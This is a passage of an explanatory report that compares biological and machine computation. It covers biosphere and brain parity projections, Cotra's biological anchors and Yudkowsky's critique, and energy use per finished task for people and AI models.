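Computing power from AI chips alone has recently grown faster, with the amount sold each quarter doubling every nine months. At that pace the gap would close in 12 years, but electricity supply would become the limit before then. At the efficiency of the AI data centre described earlier and Laughlin's 100 bit operations per FLOP, matching the biosphere would take 3 × 10^15 watts, over 800 times the world's present electricity use. If efficiency doubled every two years over those 12 years, the machines would still need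 about 15 times present use.

This kind of parity is at least physically possible. At the CMOS limit for 8-bit arithmetic, 3 × 10^29 bit operations per second would require about 2.5 × 10^12 watts, or 70 percent of the world's current electricity, excluding overheads.

### Every operation in the history of life

Kurian calculated when machines will perform as many operations as living things have since the Earth formed. He calls this date a singularity. He multiplied his rate for protein fibres, 10^41 operations per second, by the age of the Earth to get an upper limit of 10^60 operations for living things.

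For silicon, he assumed 10 billion computers running at 10^18 operations per second for 10^8 seconds, for a total of 10^36 operations over roughly the past two years. This is a deliberate overestimate, since it treats every phone and laptop as more than half as fast as the El Capitan supercomputer. The gap is a factor of 10^24, or 80 doublings. If Moore's law continued at two years per doubling, closing it would take 160 years, until about 2185. His more precise calculation gives 165 years.

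Kurian rounds up generously to get 10^60 operations. The Earth is about 1.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so even his unrounded rate of 4.65 × 10^41 operations per second gives only 7 × 10^58, which would make the projected date eight years earlier. He prefers 10^60 partly because it roughly equals the age of the universe divided by the Planck time (5.4 × 10^-44 seconds), a match he thinks may be significant.

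Comparing a two-year total with billions of years of history also makes the projected wait much longer. Machines would reach parity in throughput at 10^41 operations per second. On Kurian's assumptions, they now perform 10^28, so reaching parity would take 43 doublings, or 86 years at one doubling every two years.

Lloyd and Reilly (2025) replied to Kurian in *Natural Intelligence* with very different numbers. They count an operation whenever a biological process makes or breaks a chemical bond, and estimate the rate from the energy that photosynthesis captures. This gives 10^33 to 10^35 operations per second today and 10^50 to 10^52 over the history of life, at least 100 million times fewer than Kurian's total. But they also put the world's computers at only 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second, a million or more times below his figure. They give no parity date, but with two-year doublings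 their numbers imply 134 to 161 years, close to Kurian's result, because his two overestimates largely cancel out.

If only nerve cells count, Kurian's figure of 10^25 operations per second for all animals gives about 10^42 operations over the Earth's history. Parity would then be 40 years away, a quarter of the wait in the main result. Elsewhere the paper gives 10^40 for the same total, which would shorten the wait to 27 years.

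Ordinary computers cannot meet the 160-year date because they would need too much energy. Performing 10^60 bit operations in two years at the Landauer bound would take the output of about 120,000 Suns. The lower target of 10^41 operations per second is also impossible on Earth. At the same bound, all incoming sunlight could power only 6 × 10^37 operations per second, less than a thousandth of the target. Only logically reversible operations could avoid this limit.

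Kurian's other date is for quantum computers. He assumes they follow Neven's law, under which the number of performance doublings itself doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every two years, performance has grown 16-fold after four years, 65,536-fold after eight and 2 × 10^19-fold after twelve. He starts with 10^24 operations in the first two years after error-corrected machines outperform classical ones, and finds that quantum computers match life 14 years later. On the same assumptions, they match the observable universe after 17 years. That second result is a strong reason to doubt the growth law, and Kurian accepts that real machines will not follow it.

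The table compares the four projections for ordinary computers.

| Projection | What silicon has to match | Gap | Doubling time | Published date | Reworked date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughlin, in Nautilus | DNA copied per second | 3 × 10^7 | 10 months (implied) | About 2035 | 2051, with 18-month doublings |
| Lingam and colleagues | Signals between microbes | 4.4 × 10^9 | 3 years | 2113 | 2113 to 2153, with more signalling |
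| Gillings and colleagues | DNA in all cells | 2.7 × 10^15 | 2.2 to 2.6 years | About 2124 | 2124 to 2149 |
| Kurian | All operations in life's history | 10^24 | 2 years | About 2185 | None, unless the computers are reversible |

### The record of brain forecasts

Hans Moravec began forecasting brain parity in the 1970s. As *Robot Predictions Evolution* recounts, he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and estimated that a brain performs about 10^12 operations per second. AI researchers' computers then performed 10^6, and many people found his estimate very pessimistic. The cost of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold each decade. At that pace, a millionfold gap in 1974 would have taken 30 years to close.

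In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that by about 2010. Ten years later, he raised his estimate to 10^14.

The best-known projection, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), is that cheap machines will have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Supercomputers at the time cost tens of millions of dollars and reached a few million MIPS (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*).

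Moravec's article *Rise of the Robots* gives a good starting point for checking the forecast. It mentions Apple's new iBook, which cost $1,600 and performed over 500 MIPS. The laptop was 200,000 times too slow to match the human brain, a gap of 17.6 doublings. If speed doubled every 18 months from 1999, computers like it would reach parity in 2025.

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 at $1,999, with a peak speed of about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. Adjusted for inflation, the price of the iBook would cover the card at its launch price and probably a computer to put it in. Moravec's hardware forecast was therefore almost exactly right if graphics chips count, but they reach their peak speed only on highly parallel work. A 16-core desktop processor running ordinary programs performs perhaps 3 × 10^11 instructions per second, about 1/300 of his target.

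The card matches his speed target but does not match a brain in memory or power use. It holds 32 gigabytes in its own memory, while 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each would need about 59,000 gigabytes. It draws up to 575 watts, nearly 30 times as much as a brain.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* starts from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He thought his upper target, 10^17 operations per second, would be enough to simulate every neuron individually. Supercomputers would reach it in about 2015 if speed doubled every 12 months, or 2024 if it doubled every 18. The arithmetic gives 2014 and 2022, so he must have rounded up. The fastest machine passed 10^17 FLOP/s on the HPL test in 2018, after top speeds had doubled about every 15 months. Since then, doubling has slowed to about once every 23 months.

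In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil used a target of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he expected a supercomputer to reach around 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer around 2020. Tianhe-2 passed it in 2013. The RTX 5090 provides roughly 4 × 10^14 8-bit FLOP/s per $1,000, one-fiftieth of his target. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, a $1,000 machine will reach the target in about 2036.

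| Forecast | Target (operations per second) | Machine | Forecast date | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Supercomputer | 2010 | 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Cheap computer | 2020s | 2025, with a graphics card |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | Supercomputer | 2015 or 2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | Supercomputer | 2010 | 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer | 2020 | Not yet |

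The supercomputer dates are for HPL. These forecasters predicted hardware growth with errors of less than ten years, except for Kurzweil's forecast for personal computers. The accuracy of their hardware forecasts does not confirm their estimates of the brain. Supercomputers reached the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10^13, in 2002 and the top, 10^17, in 2018, but we cannot tell from the machines which year, if either, was the date of parity.

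A forecast can also appear to come true because someone changes the comparison. Gillings and colleagues report that information technology overtook the human brain a decade earlier than predicted, but they compare all the world's general-purpose computers with one brain. Together, those computers performed over 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, while one brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 synaptic operations per second. Divided among the 6.7 billion people alive then, the computers provided about 1.5 × 10^8 instructions per second per person, at least 6 million times less than a brain.

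### Matching the efficiency of translation

Kempes and colleagues compared supercomputers and protein building, each against its own minimum energy, and found that they differed by a factor of about 7 million, or 22.7 doublings. Supercomputers would reach parity in 34 years if their efficiency doubled every 1.5 years, in 45 years at 2 years per doubling, and in 59 years at 2.6 years per doubling, the rate Koomey measured for the period since 2000.

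These waits begin in 2013, when Tianhe-2 came into use, although the paper appeared in 2017. Repeating the calculation with KAIROS, whose gap is 190,000, shows how accurate the forecasts have been.

| Doubling time | Date from Tianhe-2 (2013) | Years from KAIROS (2026) | Date from KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 2047 | 26 | 2052 |
| 2 years | 2058 | 35 | 2061 |
| 2.6 years | 2072 | 46 | 2072 |

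The two faster forecasts have slipped by three to five years because the forecasters assumed faster progress than engineers delivered. The slowest forecast has stayed the same.

Both columns assume 1,000 bit operations per FLOP. For KAIROS, using 64 instead gives dates from 2058 to 2082, and using 10,000 gives 2047 to 2063. The post *Bit operations* extrapolates the trend in supercomputer efficiency and reaches the Landauer bound in about fifty years. Translation uses 26 times as much energy as its own bound, so on the same trend supercomputers would match its efficiency about nine years sooner.

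CMOS chips cannot reach parity by any of these dates. Scaled to 64-bit arithmetic, the limit calculated by Ho and colleagues is about 250 times KAIROS's efficiency. That allows 8 more doublings, but parity needs 17.5. Progress would stop between 2038 and 2047, with silicon still about 750 times less efficient than a ribosome. Even counting 10,000 bit operations per FLOP would leave silicon 75 times less efficient. A different technology would have to supply the remaining doublings, and nobody knows when it might start to do so or how fast it would improve.

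The CMOS limit also affects the projected dates for matching the brain's energy efficiency. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, an AI data centre whose efficiency doubles every two years would match it in 11 years, or about 2037. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the same rate gives 2051, but the brain's efficiency would then be beyond the CMOS limit.

### Which inputs matter most

A tenfold error in the estimated efficiency gap shifts the projected parity date by 5 years if efficiency doubles every 1.5 years, and by almost 9 years if it doubles every 2.6 years. The shift is the same whether the original gap was a thousandfold or a trillionfold.

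An error in the doubling time matters more when the gap is large. If doublings take 30 percent longer than expected, parity is delayed as much as if the gap were raised to the power of 1.3. This is equivalent to making the gap 38 times larger for KAIROS and translation, and 16 million times larger for Kurian's gap of 10^24.

The next table shows how the projected time to parity with translation changes when one input changes at a time. The starting point is KAIROS with a doubling time of two years and 1,000 bit operations per FLOP, which gives 35 years. This estimate ignores the CMOS limit.

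| Input | Range | Years to parity | Spread (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 1.5 to 2.6 years | 26 to 46 | 19 |
| Bit operations per FLOP | 10,000 to 64 | 28 to 43 | 15 |
| Task that the supercomputer runs | KAIROS on HPL to El Capitan on HPCG | 35 to 49 | 14 |
| Energy counted for life | All respiration to the ribosome's four ATP | 24 to 35 | 11 |
| Energy counted for translation alone | 64 to 13 times the minimum | 32 to 37 | 5 |

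Of the inputs in the table, the physical limit matters most, because it determines whether parity can be reached at all. The doubling time is second, and the bit conversion and the choice of task matter almost as much. More measurement cannot settle those last two, because they depend on the purpose of the comparison. The energy a cell uses to add an amino acid matters least, although biologists have studied it more closely than any other input. Halving it would move the parity date by only two years.

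The date when computers match the biosphere's throughput can depend more on how an operation is defined than on how fast computing capacity doubles. If capacity starts at Laughlin's figure of 6 × 10^24 bit operations per second and doubles every two years, it would match his total for DNA copying in 31 years and Kurian's total for protein fibres in 108 years. Excluding totals that would need more energy than life has removes most of that difference. The remaining estimates differ by a factor of about 100, or 13 years at the same doubling rate. Changing the doubling time from nine months to two years adds about 20 years to the wait for DNA copying.

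## Evolution's total computation and the use of parity in AI forecasts

A machine that matched a brain's throughput could do enough arithmetic for a brain's work, but it would also need the right software. Some forecasters have therefore tried to estimate how much computation it would take to find that software, using the amount evolution needed to produce human brains as a guide. The best-known estimate for evolution is about 10^41 FLOP, 200 trillion times the largest known AI training run. Forecasters disagree about whether this figure, or any other taken from biology, helps to predict when AI will match people.

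### Rerunning evolution as a search

Programmers can imitate natural selection with a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate programs, tests them, copies the best with random changes and repeats. Evolution produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works, so a big enough genetic algorithm might do the same. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how big it would have to be.

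They did not try to repeat all of evolution. Computers run on electricity, so engineers have no need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. The insights useful for AI may lie in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. The tests usually take most of the computation in a genetic algorithm, and testing a brain plausibly means simulating how it develops, learns and behaves. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, and multiplied the total by ten to cover all other animals. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life:

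10^25 neurons × 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s

The 1,000 FLOP/s is for a very simple model of a neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 1.2 million FLOP/s, and more detailed models need up to 10,000 times as much as that, which raises the total to as much as 10^44. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units could cut the total for the simple model by a factor of up to 1,000, to 10^34. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44, but their inputs do not produce the lower end.

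The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 FLOP/s. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years, so a century of progress would multiply speed by 10^15, to about 10^31 FLOP/s. That is a thousand times too slow for the version that needs the least computation and a million times too slow for the simple neuron model. More hardware or a longer run would add only a few more factors of ten, so Shulman and Bostrom judged that a century of Moore's law would not be enough.

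However, engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude of computation. Saving 25 would cut 10^37 FLOP/s to 10^12, about a hundredth of what a good graphics card now performs. They know of no good way to tell how large the savings would be, and without an estimate of them the calculation cannot give a date.

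The neuron count is also probably too high. A human neuron uses about 2 × 10^-10 watts, so 10^25 of them would need 2 × 10^15 watts, seven times the respiration of all life on Earth. Insect neurons are smaller and use less energy, but Shulman and Bostrom also deliberately chose high inputs. Most small insects, for example, may have only a few thousand neurons.

A rerun of evolution might also fail to produce intelligence. Any intelligent species will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, even if it fails on almost every other, so the existence of people does not show that success was likely. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this observation selection effect, such as similar abilities that evolved more than once. They found that this evidence rules out many ways in which intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve, but not all of them.

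### The evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she associates with world economic growth rising from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. She considered six hypotheses about how much computation training such a system would take with 2020 methods, each based on a biological quantity she calls an anchor. The largest, the evolution anchor, is all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons.

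Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the typical animal over that time, Cotra used a nematode, a tiny worm. She assumed 10^21 of them alive at once, each performing about 10^4 FLOP/s, since one well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP

Worms can stand in for all animals because there are so many of them. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 7 billion people perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and for nearly all of evolutionary history there were few people or none. Kurian's estimate for the nerve cells of all animals was also 10^25 operations per second. Insects could add more. A fruit fly has about 50 million synapses, so at one FLOP per synapse per second, 10^19 similar insects would perform 50 times as much computation as the worms. Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, with the simple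 neuron model, give a total of 3 × 10^44 FLOP, 3,000 times Cotra's.

Cotra's figure leaves out the cells that did the work of neurons before neurons existed and the chemistry inside early animals, whose DNA might take more computation to simulate than their few neurons. The omission could be large. At the 10^29 nucleotides per second estimated earlier, cells would have copied 10^45 nucleotides in the same 10^16 seconds, or 10,000 for every FLOP in the anchor.

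Simulating bodies and surroundings could add even more. If each worm's surroundings took about 10^13 FLOP/s, as much as a modern games console performs, the total would rise a billionfold to 10^50 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a simulated world needs to be so realistic. Abstract problems might select for intelligence better than an imitation of nature, and a short test could replace a whole simulated life. Cotra also expected engineers to improve on natural selection, but she left the estimate at 10^41 FLOP to make up for the omissions, a choice she calls a fudge.

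In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish these figures, so someone may have done a larger run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in the growth of training runs to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve performance.

The evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, is 2 × 10^14 times larger than Grok 4's training run, a gap of 47.5 doublings. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace they would reach the anchor in about 2046. Ordinary chips cannot do that much computation, because even at the CMOS limit for 8-bit arithmetic it would take 8 × 10^25 joules, equal to the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 15 years.

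### Biology as a yardstick

The case for using biology is that the brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so the resources it uses give at least a rough idea of what is needed. If human engineering also falls short of nature by a fairly steady factor, forecasters can correct for it. Cotra relied on a short comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her. He found that human artefacts typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

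A dialysis machine uses about 170 watts averaged over a week, while a pair of kidneys uses perhaps 0.5 watts. Solar panels convert light slightly more efficiently than leaves. But at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a panel takes about 11 years to generate electricity worth its purchase price, while the fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day. In computing, Nvidia's V100 chip was 300 times less efficient than the brain, assuming the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, or very roughly 30 times less efficient after allowing for precision and communication.

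Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's throughput, or 10^16 FLOP/s. She also used the comparison for her lifetime anchor, which is the computation that a brain does while growing up:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s (32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

She raised the estimate about a thousandfold, partly because training a model seemed to her more like making an artefact than running one.

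The comparison is least reliable for computing. A kidney and a dialysis machine both clean blood, so an engineer can measure their output in the same way, but nobody knows the brain's output in FLOP/s. The ratio also shrinks quickly. A Celeron processor from 2000 performed about 2.5 × 10^7 FLOP per joule, 2 million times less than the same brain estimate, and the V100 came out only 17 years later. The ratio therefore reflects the year of the comparison more than any general difference between evolution and engineering.

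Four of the six hypotheses use a formula based on how AI developers train models:

training FLOP = model's FLOP/s × horizon length × number of examples

The horizon length is how long a model has to work before its trainers can tell how well it did. The number of training examples grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. For three of the four anchors, Cotra assumed about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain, and horizons from one second to 32 years. The fourth, her genome anchor, uses 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte in human DNA. Her combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

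### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that no such calculation can predict when AGI (artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most intellectual work) will arrive. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He says they also use computation too differently, and that comparing computation sounds more reasonable only because people know so little about how brains compute.

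In his account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph only the first. On this view, Moravec's forecast failed even though he was nearly right about the hardware.

Yudkowsky also expects a good design to need fewer operations than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do quick tasks in about 100 successive steps, with huge numbers of cells working at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps in a row. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones with the same total number of operations, but the reverse is generally not possible. Knowledge also accumulates, so an estimate based on one year's methods will probably be too high for later years. He therefore regards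 an evolution-based figure as a predictable overestimate.

Defenders of the anchors reply that an anchor can put an upper limit on a forecast without fixing a date. Cotra thought it very likely that the evolution anchor, or a hypothesis requiring less computation, would be enough. If rerunning evolution would work, nobody needs more computation than that, whatever method they use. Yudkowsky's 20-watt example does not refute this. But an upper limit is consistent with any earlier date, and this one holds only if evolution was not extraordinarily lucky and simulating the environment takes little computation.

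Her model also allowed for better algorithms, which she expected to cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Yudkowsky replied that, at about this pace, the methods of 2006 should have matched the AI of 2021 with only about 50 times as much computation. He found this absurd because researchers in 2006 could barely train networks with more than a few layers.

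### How the forecast has fared

Later data support him on this point. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that algorithms improved about threefold a year, which compounds to a factor of 14 million over 15 years instead of 50. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, a task where the easiest improvements had already been made. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

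Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. Cotra's inputs implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. In 2022 she moved her median date to 2040. A year later Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, the result was 2030.

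A simple projection shows how much the growth rate matters. It starts from about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and leaves out the other parts of Cotra's model. The lifetime figure includes her adjustment for amounts of computation that companies had already tried or could easily afford.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
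| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon (hours to years) | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, computing requirements that differ by a factor of 10 trillion are met only 12 years apart. Correcting the growth rate moves the projected date for the evolution requirement by 15 years. By the corrected date of 2037, algorithms would be about 200 million times more efficient, so the actual computation would be only about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, too little to rerun evolution.

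The lifetime hypothesis has already been tested. On these figures, effective compute passed 10^28 FLOP in about 2025, but the world economy is not growing at 30 percent a year.

Astral Codex Ten also rules out the short-horizon hypothesis, because AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds and, according to measurements by METR, an AI testing organisation, are close to managing tasks that take a day. This reasoning confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with Cotra's horizon, which describes the examples used in training. A model trained mostly on short examples may still learn to do long tasks. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, so their success at tasks that take hours could equally be evidence that short horizons are enough.

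Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with expecting smooth progress from more computation, and finds no sign so far of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. It credits Yudkowsky with expecting AGI well before 2050, but that credit is premature because AGI has not arrived by most definitions. The corrected model's date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect, but they look at the same trends as the model, so the agreement does not confirm the date.

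### What current systems do, and on what hardware

AI systems now do some work that takes skilled people a long time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. It built them by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

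Many such systems use less computation than a brain is thought to perform. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. At two FLOPs per parameter and 50 tokens a second, this is

37 × 10^9 × 2 × 50 = 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is below even 10^13, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, although processing long documents raises the figure. The model writes essays and code faster than any person. A machine therefore does not need to match the brain's throughput to do many kinds of intellectual work. It may still need to match it to do everything a brain does, including controlling a body and learning quickly from experience.

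Hardware parity with the brain is also not sufficient for human-level AI. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range for the brain, in 2008, but no program at the time could have used it to write a competent essay. Software was missing, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, and so was the computation needed to train it.

Peak throughput is also a poor guide to how much work a chip can do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73 percent of this capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the peak computing power. One of them, the GB300,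 can do eight times as much of this work as the older H200, largely because of better memory and faster links between chips. These figures are calculated, and in a test with one large model the GB300 achieved about half the predicted rate.

### Energy per finished task

Comparing energy per finished task avoids the need to define an operation. If a person takes 50 minutes to write a 250-word page, the brain uses 60 kilojoules in that time, and the whole body, at about 100 watts, uses 300 kilojoules. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 0.9 kilojoules, including cooling and idle machines. If one prompt produces an acceptable page, the model uses about 70 times less energy than the writer's brain.

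People disagree about what else to include. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has argued that anyone who counts the energy used to train a model should also count the 20 years of food it takes to raise a person. A person using 100 watts needs 6.3 × 10^10 joules of food over 20 years. Training Grok 4 took about 5 to 9 × 10^14 joules, at the 1.0 to 1.8 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP estimated earlier for AI data centres. That energy would feed 8,000 to 14,000 people until they were 20, but a model can serve far more users than one person can.

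In the table, the energy used for the writer's upbringing is divided over 80,000 hours of work, and the energy used for the AI's training is divided over a billion prompts a day for a year. The last row's figure for the writer is 50 minutes of the average American's total energy use, at a rate of about 9,400 watts.

| What is counted | Person, one page (kJ) | Model, one prompt (kJ) |
|---|---|---|
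| Brain, or running the model | 60 | 0.9 |
| Whole body | 300 | 0.9 |
| Whole body and upbringing, or running and training | 960 | 2.2 to 3.3 |
| Share of national energy use | 28,000 | – |

On these assumptions, adding upbringing and training roughly triples both sides, so the ratio hardly changes. Counting only one of them would shift the ratio about threefold. The wider boundary in the last row has a much larger effect. Bill Tomlinson and colleagues used a similar boundary in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, assigning a writer the average emissions of a resident. They found that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page than a human writer.

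Which energy to count depends on the decision. Someone choosing whether a person or a model should write a page can ignore food, upbringing and past training, because that energy has already been used or will be used either way. But the time a person spends on the model's work counts. Five minutes of checking uses 30 kilojoules, as much as about 35 prompts.

Longer tasks can reverse the result. Electricity makes up about 9 percent of the cost of buying and running an H100. If it makes up the same share of the $1,000 for a Firefox attack, the model used up to about 900 kilowatt-hours, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A human body would take about 9,000 working hours, or four and a half years, to use that much energy. An expert would probably need weeks or months for the attack, so the person would use less energy than the model. But the average American's total energy use reaches 900 kilowatt-hours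 in four days, and by that measure the model would be more efficient.

These examples also show that parity in energy per operation is neither necessary nor sufficient for parity in energy per task. An AI data centre uses about 50 times as much energy per FLOP as a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s, but the model wrote the page with less energy. The 900 kilowatt-hours for the Firefox attack would power about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. An expert's brain would perform only 6 × 10^20 FLOP in a month of working hours, so if the expert finished in a month, even a chip that matched the brain's energy per FLOP would use five times as much energy as the brain.

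Companies can replace human work without either kind of parity. Electricity accounts for at most about $90 of the $1,000 in this example, and a month of an expert's time costs far more than $1,000.
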